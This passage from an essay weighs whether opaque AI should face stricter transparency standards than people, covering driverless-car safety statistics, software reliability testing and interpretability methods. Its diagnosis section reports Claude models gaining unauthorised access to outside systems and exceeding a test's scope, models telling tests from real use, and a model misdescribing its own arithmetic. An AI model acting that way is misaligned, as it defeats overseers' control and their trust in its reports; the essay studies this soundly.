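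Post-hoc explanation tools have no such effect on the models they describe. LIME, for example, alters a model's inputs, records how the output changes, and fits a simpler model that approximates the original for cases similar to the one being explained. Peters imagines software that predicts reoffending from ethnicity, and a tool that reports age as the reason because the two are correlated in the records. The report will stay wrong until a programmer notices, whereas a parole officer who wrongly cited age would be under pressure to start basing decisions on age.

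Another philosopher, Buckner, cites the experiments with switched photographs as evidence that human decisions are as opaque as those of neural networks. Peters disagrees, arguing that the participants failed to notice a switch but were not tested on whether they would stand by the reasons they gave. In follow-up studies, people who had given reasons for choosing a face they had not chosen went on to choose it when they saw the pair again. In another experiment, Strandberg and colleagues misled people about their own answers to political questions. Many defended the opposite of their original view, and the change was still there a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for the new view.

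Commitment to the reasons they give does make people more predictable, but predicting their decisions does not show what caused an earlier mistake. A surgeon might damage an artery because she is exhausted, yet sincerely blame poor visibility. She would be careful to get a clear view next time, but she might be just as tired. Her commitment to the reason she gave could even hide the real cause, because her later behaviour would fit her explanation. Where consistency is itself the aim, as in lending or sentencing, the effect Peters describes is more valuable.

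Peters also argues that a doctor's hunches can come from training that she once followed consciously and has since forgotten. Other doctors examined and approved that training, while a network's responses come from correlations that nobody approved. But Peters accepts that people absorb prejudices in the same way. He concludes only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent. In 2022 he knew of no experiment that had compared how well human and AI explanations predict later decisions.

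His contrast applies to a black box paired with a separate explanation tool. In an inherently interpretable model, such as a points-based score, the displayed reasons always determine the decision. Language models can generate reasons before they act, but their explanations of their own reasoning are unreliable.

### When machines might need a higher standard

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, describe two kinds of situation that justify a higher standard for algorithms. One is a fault in the design. In 2018, Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, crashed and killed 189 people. The aircraft's stability software relied heavily on a single sensor to measure the plane's angle. The sensor gave a false reading, and the software pushed the nose down. To prevent another crash, engineers had to know that the software depended on one sensor. It would not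 have helped them to hear that the software "believed" the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct it.

People can malfunction too, as when a neurological disorder explains a patient's involuntary swearing better than an intention to insult someone. But neuroscientists usually cannot trace a decision to the wiring of a brain or rewire the brain to prevent another like it, whereas engineers can often do both with software. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that this control makes people more responsible for what algorithms do, so algorithms should by default meet a higher standard than people. They accept that the drawbacks might sometimes override this default, for instance if the higher standard kept out a powerful but opaque system that could lead to a breakthrough.

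This is an objection to the second premise, and Zerilli and colleagues allowed for it. They accept that a double standard would probably be justified if AI became far more accurate and less discriminatory than people. They saw no similar case for a double standard on transparency, because they knew of nobody who had argued that algorithms could be more transparent than people. Günther and Kasirzadeh do argue this. However, their example is less useful for judging neural networks, because people wrote the rules in Boeing's software. The example shows why investigators should look for a design fault, but it doesn't show what to do with a system if they can't find one.

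The other situation is what Günther and Kasirzadeh call a proper black box, which may be working correctly although nobody can put its reasons into words. They imagine a network that takes 1,200 pixel values, x₁ to x₁₂₀₀, and decides whether a picture contains a dog. Its answer might depend partly on the quantity x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅, which corresponds to no belief about dogs. Someone might learn that the network would have found a dog if the second pixel had been blue, but this would not help them predict its answer for the next picture.

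If Günther and Kasirzadeh are right, the first premise is false for such networks, since a person can at least say that the animal had four legs and a tail. Their conclusion that people must fall back on explaining the network's design is less convincing. An engineer can know how many layers a network has and still have no idea why it missed a particular dog. But the engineer can also add a fence to the picture, or remove the dog's collar, and see whether the answer changes. The feature of the scene that causes the failure can be easy to name even when the pixel formula is meaningless to people.

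Hill disputes only the second premise, arguing that even if AI is as transparent as people are, its hidden processes may be more dangerous than theirs. Human processes evolved slowly in similar environments and are much the same from one person to the next, while AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and pursue different goals. Hill mentions the fear that an AI might turn the universe into paper clips while following its instructions, which no human decision-maker would choose to do. A more ordinary example is discrimination. People will go on being racist in predictable ways, but an algorithm may be racist in new ways that are harder to detect.

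Hill would judge humans and AI by the same standard, which takes account of how stable, uniform and safe their hidden processes are. He thinks that if new kinds of humans appeared who developed as rapidly and variously as AI, and who might be as indifferent to human concerns, nobody should trust them with decisions either.

This is the strongest reply to the second premise, because two equally opaque decision-makers need not be equally risky. But Hill gives no measurements of stability, and he compares people with AI systems in general. One fixed version of a braking network may be more stable than any driver, since it does not get tired or angry. However, an update can change its behaviour overnight, and another company's network may fail in quite different ways. His argument is therefore most persuasive for a new or recently updated system, and becomes less so as people gain experience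 with an unchanged version.

### One fault in ten thousand cars

Hill emphasises how much AI systems differ from one another, but copies of the same system hardly differ at all, so they tend to share the same faults. Suppose a city has 10,000 drivers, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of having a dangerous blind spot for bicycle trailers. On average, ten of them will have it, and almost certainly fewer than 25. If they are replaced by 10,000 driverless cars running one program, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of the same blind spot, the average is still ten cars, but either none of them has the fault or all 10,000 do.

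Zerilli and colleagues consider the objection that one algorithm can affect far more people than one human decision-maker. They reply that some people's decisions, such as those of supreme court judges, also affect millions, and that the standard of transparency should depend on what is at stake, whoever decides. By that rule, a fleet of self-driving vehicles should face a demanding standard. Comparing its software with a single driver understates the stakes, because the software affects as many journeys as an official who sets the training for every driver in the city. It therefore deserves at least as much scrutiny as that official.

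Human errors are not fully independent either. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers tended to choose items from the same end of the table, and doctors who learned from the same textbook may all repeat its mistakes. But people vary in experience and attention, so they are less likely to fail in the same way at the same time.

A shared fault is also easier to find. If each car meets a cyclist with a trailer once every hundred days, the fleet meets about a hundred a day. If the cars brake late nine times out of ten, the company has about 90 examples by the first evening, provided it records them and somebody is looking for them. A single driver with the same fault would produce about one example in three months, and probably nobody would connect it with another driver's. Once engineers have a fix, they can send it to every car, whereas a city would have to retrain its drivers one at a time.

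A shared fault therefore strengthens the case for diagnosability before approval and makes diagnosis more worthwhile afterwards. It also gives operators a reason to start with a small fleet. With 100 cars on the road instead of 10,000, the same fault would cause about one late braking a day while engineers looked for the cause.

### Familiar failures, penalties and reruns

People know a great deal about how other people fail. Drivers get tired, drink, look at their phones and misjudge speed in fog, and laws already cover alcohol and lorry drivers' working hours. These precautions work without anyone having to explain a particular driver's brain. A network that classifies a stop sign with a sticky note on it as a speed limit sign fails in a way that road designers had no reason to expect. This difference is a reason to hold machines to a higher standard, at least until people have learned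 how a given kind of system fails.

The experiment with judges and radiologists suggests that some of this familiarity is an illusion. Accident records are more reliable than the feeling of understanding another person, and people can collect the same kind of records about machines.

Investigators can also question people. A driver can say where she was looking, whether the sun was in her eyes and what she thought the cyclist was going to do. Given the experiments, an investigator should treat her account of why she braked late as a lead to check, but it may still save weeks of work. Investigators cannot question a car in this way. Its logs may be a better record of what it detected and when, and they are often better evidence of what happened than a driver's account, but a driver is better able to suggest causes that nobody had thought to record.

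Institutions add further checks on human decisions. The philosopher Maclure, whose work Peters discusses, argues that legal norms and social checks can make up for the limits of individual minds. Zerilli and colleagues are doubtful, because groups sometimes accept a reason without considering whether it is a good one. They cite a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues, in which people were more willing to let someone jump a photocopier queue if the request included a reason, even one that explained nothing, such as having to make copies. They also object to comparing a lone machine with a committee. A hospital panel that reviews the cancers a doctor missed can also review those an AI scan reader missed, so institutional checks need not favour either side.

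Unlike software, a careless driver can lose her licence or go to prison. Zerilli and colleagues answer that people need penalties because their motives can lead them astray, while a machine has no such motives. That is right about the software, but the company that makes it does have such motives. It may gain by releasing a system early or keeping quiet about a fault, so the threat of a penalty has to fall on the company. Courts will find it harder to show that the company was careless if nobody can tell whether an accident came from the system's training data, a broken sensor or bad luck. Overall, the difference in penalties favours a higher standard for machines.

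The largest difference is that machines are easier to study. Nisbett and Wilson could not take one shopper back to the moment before she saw the stockings and rearrange the table, so they had to compare many shoppers. An engineer can make a thousand identical copies of a model, show each copy the same scene with one change, and compare the results. Memory of earlier trials, boredom and the wish to please the experimenter do not affect those results. The engineer can also record the activity of every neuron in the network, which nobody can do with a driver's brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that people, unlike machines, have a right to privacy that protects them from intrusive examination.

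So the first premise may be true in a way that weakens the argument. If opaque AI is easier to investigate than people are, regulators can ask for investigations of it that would be impossible or indecent with a person. This difference in treatment is not unfair, and where an investigation is cheap and failures are dangerous, the system's maker has little excuse for skipping it. But being easier to investigate does not justify banning every system whose failures remain unexplained, and it helps only those who have access to the model.

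### Driving tests for people and machines

Societies let people do dangerous work even though their reasoning cannot be fully inspected, but they require checks. In Britain, a learner driver has to read a number plate from 20 metres away, pass a theory test and drive for about 40 minutes with an examiner. Doctors pass examinations, work for years under supervision, and in the UK normally have to show every five years that they are still fit to practise. Airline pilots have regular medical examinations and return to a simulator to show that they can handle emergencies.

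Zerilli and colleagues distinguish accreditation, which establishes that a decision-maker has suitable qualifications, from performance auditing, which checks over time that it does the work properly. They would require strong performance audits and some form of certification for sensitive work such as medical screening and parole, but accept accreditation alone for film recommendations. They would apply the same rule to people and machines. This is reasonable, but the same test may reveal much less about a machine than about a person.

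Suppose a learner driver makes dangerous mistakes at random, on average once in every 100 hours of driving. She has a more than 99% chance of getting through a 40-minute driving test without making one, so the test alone cannot identify her as dangerous. Examiners can rely on such a short test because they already know a lot about people. Someone who reads number plates, stops at junctions and watches for pedestrians will almost certainly recognise a cyclist with a trailer, even if none appears during the test, because she has spent years learning what objects are and how they move.

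A neural network might drive perfectly for 40 minutes and still fail to recognise a trailer, because abilities that go together in people need not go together in a machine. Written examinations have the same weakness when a machine takes them. A medical student who answers 200 well-chosen questions probably understands much that the examiners did not ask about, whereas a model might have learned patterns that work for those questions and little else. To be as sure of a machine, examiners would have to test directly many of the things they take for granted in a person.

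Medical checks for drivers carry over only partly to self-driving cars. Engineers can inspect a car's cameras and processors much as an optician tests a driver's eyes, and a dirty lens or an overheating chip is as good a warning as poor eyesight. But doctors also know that certain symptoms, such as blackouts, predict accidents, while a neural network with a gap in its training may have no symptom that an inspection could find.

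Supervised practice can reveal more about a machine than about a person. A supervisor can judge a trainee doctor only by the cases that trainee handles, but a company can put safety drivers in 100 cars. If the cars all run the same software in similar conditions, every hour driven in any of them is evidence about that software. The company can also have the software make decisions without controlling the car while a person drives, then study every disagreement between them. In both cases, supervision can't show how the trainee or the software would handle a situation that never comes up.

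Retesting a machine is quick, because examiners can run the same version through thousands of simulated emergencies in a night, but the tests have to be timed differently from those for people. A person's eyesight and reactions usually decline over years, so testing at fixed intervals makes sense. A network's weights stay the same until somebody updates them, and then its behaviour can change all at once. The conditions it operates in can also change, which is known as distribution shift. A software licence would therefore have to apply to a specific version and operating domain, with new tests whenever either changed.

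## Can a good safety record replace a diagnosis?

Although a 40-minute driving test reveals little about a neural network, 100 million miles of driving could reveal a great deal, and critics of the precondition rule argue that such a record should be enough to justify using a system without a diagnosis. Doctors already prescribe some drugs because trials have shown that they work, even though no one knows why, and a driverless car or an AI that reads medical scans might qualify in the same way. However, the failures people fear most are rare, so even a very long record may not contain one.

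### Trust without understanding

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) defends this position for medical AI. It first criticizes the main alternative, making black boxes transparent. Suppose a network classifies moles, and a second program draws a heatmap of the areas that led to each classification. A doctor who relies on the heatmap needs some reason to think it matches what the network did. But the second program may be just as opaque, in which case she needs reasons to trust both programs.

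This is a good argument against trusting post-hoc explanations without checking them, but it does not apply to inherently interpretable models or to diagnosis by experiment. Engineers who delete the trailer from a simulated scene and see the car stop in time are testing the driving system directly, without relying on a second program to explain it.

Durán and Jongsma propose computational reliabilism, which Durán and Formanek had developed for computer simulations. It holds that people are justified in believing a system's results if a reliable process produced them, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. For example, hospital staff would be justified in believing that a reliable program had calculated the right dose of chemotherapy, even if none of them could follow the calculation.

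One reliabilist account uses four indicators of a system's reliability. Developers can compare the system's answers with known solutions and experimental data. They can test whether a result is only an artefact of how they built the model. They can also review the past successes and failures of such systems, and ask experts to judge the results. A safety record is therefore only part of the evidence this account requires.

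The definition doesn't say how often a system must be right, and "most of the time" is a poor standard for chemotherapy. Reliability also depends on the setting. Durán and Jongsma mention that Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at a hospital in New York and one in Copenhagen. And a reliable system still makes mistakes. If the dose program is right for 99% of patients, a doctor who sees a strange dose for an unusual patient can't tell from that record whether this patient is in the other 1%.

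Durán and Jongsma accept that a justified belief does not by itself justify acting on it. If a reliable algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby, one doctor may give antibiotics immediately, while another may wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) discuss this gap between belief and action in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, and still see reasons to fear such algorithms.

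Durán and Jongsma are also less hostile to transparency than their title suggests. They write that reliabilism does not require transparency, but later call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a black box is reliable. Their paper therefore gives only limited support for dropping diagnosis altogether. They also do not say how much evidence of reliability is enough, which is partly a statistical question.

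### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a system has the same probability p of failing in every trial, where a trial might be a mile or an hour of flight, and that trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after such a run, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a clean run of that length would happen less than 5% of the time. So the company that retrained its network without a diagnosis needed about 3,000 clean encounters with cyclists to rule out the old failure rate of one in 1,000.

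*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, did this calculation for road deaths. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Driverless cars would have to cover 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died, the distance required would rise to about 435 million miles.

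Showing that the cars are better than people takes far longer. If their death rate were 20% lower than human drivers', a study would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the same fleet would take 500 years to drive that far. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 161 million miles would be enough to detect a 20% improvement in the injury rate.

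These fleets are small by today's standards. One post in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on an engineering mailing list, points out that 100,000 cars driving for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take that many miles to estimate a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20%. But they were asking what test drives could prove before release, and a fleet that size would probably be carrying the public already, so the proof would come after people had taken the risk.

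### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation's target is much harder to test. For critical systems on airliners, it is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, so a test would need about 3 billion hours without such a failure. A thousand aircraft flying without a break would take more than 340 years to fly that many hours. The target is reasonable, though. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calculates that if a critical system met it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one in ten chance of a catastrophic failure of that system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

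*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, considers ways to shorten testing, such as running many copies of the software at once. If the software has a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, even 10,000 copies would run for about 114 years, on average, before the first failure.

Another approach is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of a wrong answer fell from 98% after the first bug was fixed to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Testing finds the common faults early and leaves the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of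 the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Engineers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, far more failures coincided than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for every version. Likewise, the radar brake proposed earlier for the late-braking car would probably help, but a low trailer might be hard for both radar and camera to detect, so engineers can't multiply the two failure rates.

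Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how confident a clean record should make someone who starts with no opinion about a program. After seeing it run for t₀ hours without failing, that person should put the chance of another t clean hours at t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of 1,000 more is only 50%, and the chance of a billion more is about one in a million. Anyone who is much more confident than this must have had good reasons before the test began, such as a very simple design or one that differs only slightly from a trusted predecessor. Those reasons come from understanding the system, so a record of very rare failures cannot fully replace understanding.

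In practice, developers have some idea of how safe a car is before they put it on the road. In another post in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher who had revisited Kalra and Paddock's problem suggests asking how much the driving adds to the confidence developers already had. This is a fairer question, but it requires developers to show where that earlier confidence came from, which is harder with a neural network because its weights are learned in training rather than chosen by engineers.

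In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument after 20 years and found its basic message still valid. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but this raised the question of whether the simulator and the program that marked the answers could be trusted. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can prove, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

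### Waymo's 270 million miles

Waymo, a driverless taxi company, now has a record almost as long as the one in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation. Its latest analysis covers more than 270 million miles without a human driver in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco through June 2026. Waymo found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

To make this comparison, the company multiplies a human crash rate by the distance its cars drove, which gives the number of crashes that people would have had. It then subtracts the crashes its own cars had, whoever was at fault. The results that Waymo publishes imply roughly these totals:

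| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,026 | 185 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 435 | 78 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

The result depends heavily on which human crash rate it is compared with. Waymo (2026) compares its cars with people driving in the same areas over the same period. Its data files also include what Waymo (2025) calls a dynamic benchmark, which adjusts for where in a city the cars drive. Suppose people have four injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and one in its suburbs, and do 80% of their driving in the suburbs. Their average is 1.6. A taxi fleet that does three quarters of its driving in the centre should be compared with a rate of 3.25. If the fleet had two injury crashes per million miles, it would be safer than people even though its rate is higher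 than their average.

Other biases are harder to remove. People do not report every crash to the police, while Waymo must report its crashes to the federal road safety regulator, so an uncorrected comparison would make Waymo look worse than it is. But the human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so the cars' advantage over a sober, attentive driver is probably smaller than 82%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by car insurers, separately analysed 736 crash reports that companies had sent to the regulator between July 2021 and December 2024 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It kept only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for people.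 Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to the company's own figure.

This is strong support, because the difference is much too large to be chance. But the IIHS relied on the companies' own reports, and its head said the finding applied "on a limited scale". The results also varied by city. AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than people's in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

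The record can show much less about deaths. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles. An equally dangerous fleet would have had at most one death about 20% of the time, so even a very low count would be weak evidence that the fleet is safer. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city taxis because it includes rural roads and freeways. Waymo's main figures combine deaths with serious injuries. The large reduction in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, provided that fatal crashes and injury crashes have much the same causes.

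### How a good record can mislead

Waymo changed its software over the course of those miles. Its published total rose by about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. If a single version had driven all 50 million without a death, its record would only show that it caused at most six deaths per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

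Ignoring all miles driven before an update would be too strict, since most updates probably leave most behaviour unchanged, but somebody has to show that this is true of each update. Littlewood and Strigini accept that a series of small improvements can build up trust, as long as the interactions between a system's parts are simple and well understood. They also warn that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do. Diagnosis helps because engineers who know what caused earlier failures can rerun the relevant scenes on each new version. This can show that an old fault has not returned, but it cannot rule out new ones.

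Distribution shift has a similar effect even when the software stays the same. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, which analysts see as a limitation. The record is therefore weak evidence about how safely the cars would drive in a mountain village. It is also weak evidence about freeways, because Waymo compares its cars with human crash rates on surface streets, which exclude freeways.

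If engineers have traced late braking to trailers, they can find out how common trailers are in the next city before sending cars there. Diagnosis is less useful for weaknesses that have never caused a failure. For those, a company can start with a few cars in each new place and build a separate safety record there, although that record shows little about the risk of deaths until the fleet has driven a very long way.

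An average can also hide a severe failure in a rare situation. Suppose a cyclist with a trailer crosses a car's path about once every million miles, and human drivers hit one in 1,000 of these cyclists while driverless cars hit one in ten. Over 271 million miles, human drivers would probably hit none and driverless cars would hit about 27. If the driverless cars had 158 other injury crashes, their total would be 185, the same as Waymo's and still 82% lower than that of human drivers. Yet at each crossing, a parent towing a child in a trailer would be 100 times as likely to be hit by a driverless car as by a human driver. Fixing the fault would improve the overall reduction only from 82% to 85%, so a company that looked only at the average would have little reason to search for it.

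Diagnosis helps most in cases like this. An analyst could find the problem by breaking the record down, but only if they thought to use trailers as a category, and crash statistics may not record them. Engineers who investigated even three or four of the 27 crashes would probably notice what they had in common.

Even a detailed breakdown leaves out failures that have not happened yet. The 3/n formula treats each mile as an independent trial, but cars running the same software can fail together. If a power cut turned off every traffic light in a city, thousands of cars might make the same mistake within minutes, and their earlier miles would not have included that situation. Nobody can diagnose a failure before it occurs, so the company would have to imagine the power cut and simulate it.

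## How far can today's AI systems be diagnosed?

If the company simulates the power cut and its cars stop in the middle of junctions, it still has to find out why. Engineers have several methods for this, some much deeper than others, and researchers have measured how well most of them work. Much of the recent work concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, but similar methods apply to cars.

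### Logs and replays

The shallowest method is to record what a system received and did, and then run the system again. For a language model, the record is a transcript of its instructions, its output and any actions it took on a computer. Somebody who finds the right transcript can use it to work out the order of events and which action did the damage.

Finding all of an AI system's failures can be hard. In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some tests that had internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs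 of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed any. This search found no further case as serious.

Part of the cause was a misconfiguration that connected Claude to the open internet, although according to its instructions it was in a simulation without internet access. Engineers can fix that without studying the model. It is harder to determine whether Claude mistook the real systems for part of the simulation, because a log records what a model did and wrote, but not what produced the behaviour.

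Rerunning a model may not reproduce the behaviour being investigated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs. If every run had the same chance of this, a single rerun would fail to reproduce the behaviour 79% of the time, and investigators would need 13 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

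Some of this variation is deliberate, since the software that runs a language model usually picks each word at random from the model's list of likely ones. But answers can still vary with the randomness switched off. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab switched it off, sent one prompt to an open model 1,000 times, and got 80 different answers. The server was processing requests in groups, and the size of a group affected the order in which it added numbers, which changed how it rounded them. When the researchers fixed the order, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the model ran more slowly. An answer can therefore be replayed exactly, but mainly by whoever controls the server.

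### Changing the input

Engineers learn much more from a replay when they change one thing in it, as they did when they deleted the trailer. The method doesn't require access to the weights, so a regulator or a court's expert could use it.

Testing one change at a time can still miss a cause that has a backup. Suppose the car brakes late if the cyclist is towing a trailer or if a puddle reflects the headlights, and the scene contains both. Removing either one alone makes no difference, so engineers will rule out both. Testing pairs would solve this, but a scene with 20 removable features has 190 pairs, and just over a million combinations in all, so engineers need some idea of where to look.

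It is also difficult to change only one thing in a language model's prompt. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar et al., 2023) found that changing only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing and punctuation, shifted the accuracy of one Llama 2 model by up to 76 percentage points. If deleting an applicant's age from a prompt changes the decision, the cause may therefore be a comma that was deleted with it. An investigator can test for this by also making several edits that should not affect the decision and checking that deleting the age has a larger effect than they do.

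A newer problem is that rerunning an incident may change the model's behaviour. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. Engineers who remove a feature and rebuild the incident in a test environment might therefore see good behaviour and wrongly conclude that the feature was the cause.

### Attribution maps

An attribution map marks the parts of an input that influenced the output, usually as a heatmap over an image. Making one takes far less computing than rerunning the system thousands of times. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which is how much the output changes when one pixel changes very slightly.

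The gradient can be misleading when the output has levelled off. For example, a detector's confidence that there is a cyclist might be min(x, 1), where x is the strength of the evidence in one part of the image. At x = 2, the detector is fully confident and a slight change in x has no effect, so the gradient is zero, even though the confidence would fall to zero if x did. Integrated gradients, a more elaborate method, averages the gradient along a path from a baseline that the analyst chooses to the actual input, then multiplies the average by the distance between them. With a baseline of 0, the result is ½ × 2 = 1, which attributes all of the confidence to x, but with a baseline of 1, it is 0 × 1 = 0, which attributes none of it to x.

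Doubts about these maps became widespread after Adebayo and colleagues published *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* in 2018. The researchers replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, which should greatly change any map of what the network had learned. The maps from two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, hardly changed. Those from plain gradients and ordinary Grad-CAM changed more. But this was a minimal test, since a map can depend on the weights and still mark the wrong pixels.

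Researchers have since tested whether the marked pixels matter. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Hooker and colleagues deleted the pixels that a method ranked highest, retrained the network on what was left and measured how far its accuracy fell. They compared this with deleting pixels at random, which does surprisingly little harm. Randomly deleting 90% of the pixels and retraining lowered the share of photographs classified correctly from 76.7% to 63.5%. Several popular methods were no better than random selection at finding pixels that mattered, and only certain methods that combine many noisy maps were clearly better. Other tests use networks with planted faults, so that the right answer is known in advance.

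Attribution methods also have a theoretical limit. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Bilodeau and colleagues proved that integrated gradients and SHAP, another widely used method, can do no better than random guessing when people use them to infer how a flexible model would respond to a change. They suggest making the change and rerunning the model, many times if necessary. An attribution map is therefore useful mainly for choosing what to change first. If the heatmap is brightest over the trailer, engineers should start by deleting the trailer, but they shouldn't end the investigation based on the heatmap alone.

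### Features and circuits

All of these methods treat the network as a single unit. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what happens inside it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field and ask whether knowing how models work makes them safer.

Researchers have usually assumed that one neuron can respond to several unrelated things, so they look for patterns of activity across many neurons, which they call features. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder. It takes the activity a of one layer, a long list of numbers, and approximates it as a sum of learned patterns:

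a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here d₁ to dₘ are the patterns, b is a constant, and training makes nearly all of the strengths f₁ to fₘ zero for any given input. If f₇ is large only when the text mentions Texas, researchers label the seventh pattern "Texas". A circuit is a chain of features that affect one another on the way to an output. According to Barez and colleagues, by mid-2024 sparse autoencoders could extract features from models with billions of parameters.

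At its best, the method shows an intermediate step that no log could contain. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found Texas features active between the word "Dallas" and the answer, "Austin". When they swapped in California features, the model answered "Sacramento", which shows that the features helped cause the answer and did not merely accompany it.

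Lindsey and colleagues could satisfactorily explain the model's behavior on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a successful explanation describes a more readable copy of the network rather than the network itself. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025), reports that the best copy of a small research model chose the same next word as the original only about half the time. The features may also be unstable. When Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points, with 131,000 features in each, only about 30% of the features matched. If two investigators can extract such different sets of features from one network, they should not rely heavily on either set until someone has changed the features and tested the effects.

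For now, simpler methods often do as well. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites the AxBench benchmark, on which prompting and further training often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. It also discusses the MIB benchmark, on which sparse autoencoder features were no better than raw neuron activity for locating the variables a model uses.

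Orgad and colleagues want researchers to judge interpretability by whether it leads to a decision that nobody would otherwise have made. The field does not do well by this measure. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who found them not actionable enough. Many studies examine how a model chooses a single next word, while real use involves thousands. A developer tracing a failure may learn that layers 7 and 9 interact, which doesn't help them decide what to change.

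Even a correct finding may not lead to a repair. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (Yang, 2026) cites work by Basu and colleagues in which a language model's output was often wrong even though its internal activity contained the right information. Several interpretability tools failed to reliably close the gap between the two. InternVL3.5, the model that did badly on a spatial driving task, had the same kind of gap.

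The results are more encouraging for the deepest cause, the training data. Influence functions estimate how a model's output would change if one training example were missing, without retraining the model for every example. In a robotics study described by Orgad and colleagues, Agia and colleagues used influence functions to find harmful demonstrations and matched the best existing results with 33% of the original data. Engineers investigating a car that brakes late could use the same technique to list the images that contributed most to the network's failure to respond to trailers. Because the estimates are approximate, the engineers would have to retrain the network without those images to confirm the diagnosis.

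Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current methods can handle the failures that behavioural tests miss, and they warn that a partial understanding can create false confidence. Bengio and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably explain a general-purpose model's outputs, and that interpretability methods can mislead because they simplify. Shallower kinds of diagnosis are still possible, and would probably be enough for the car that braked late.

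### Written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning, or "chain of thought", before answering. Reading this text is the easiest way to diagnose a model, because it is in plain language and the reader needs neither mathematics nor access to the weights. But reading it diagnoses the model only if the text matches the computation that produced the answer.

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer is sometimes clearly wrong. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described carrying the one, as taught in schools. However, the model gave that explanation after answering, and reasoning written beforehand is more likely to affect the result.

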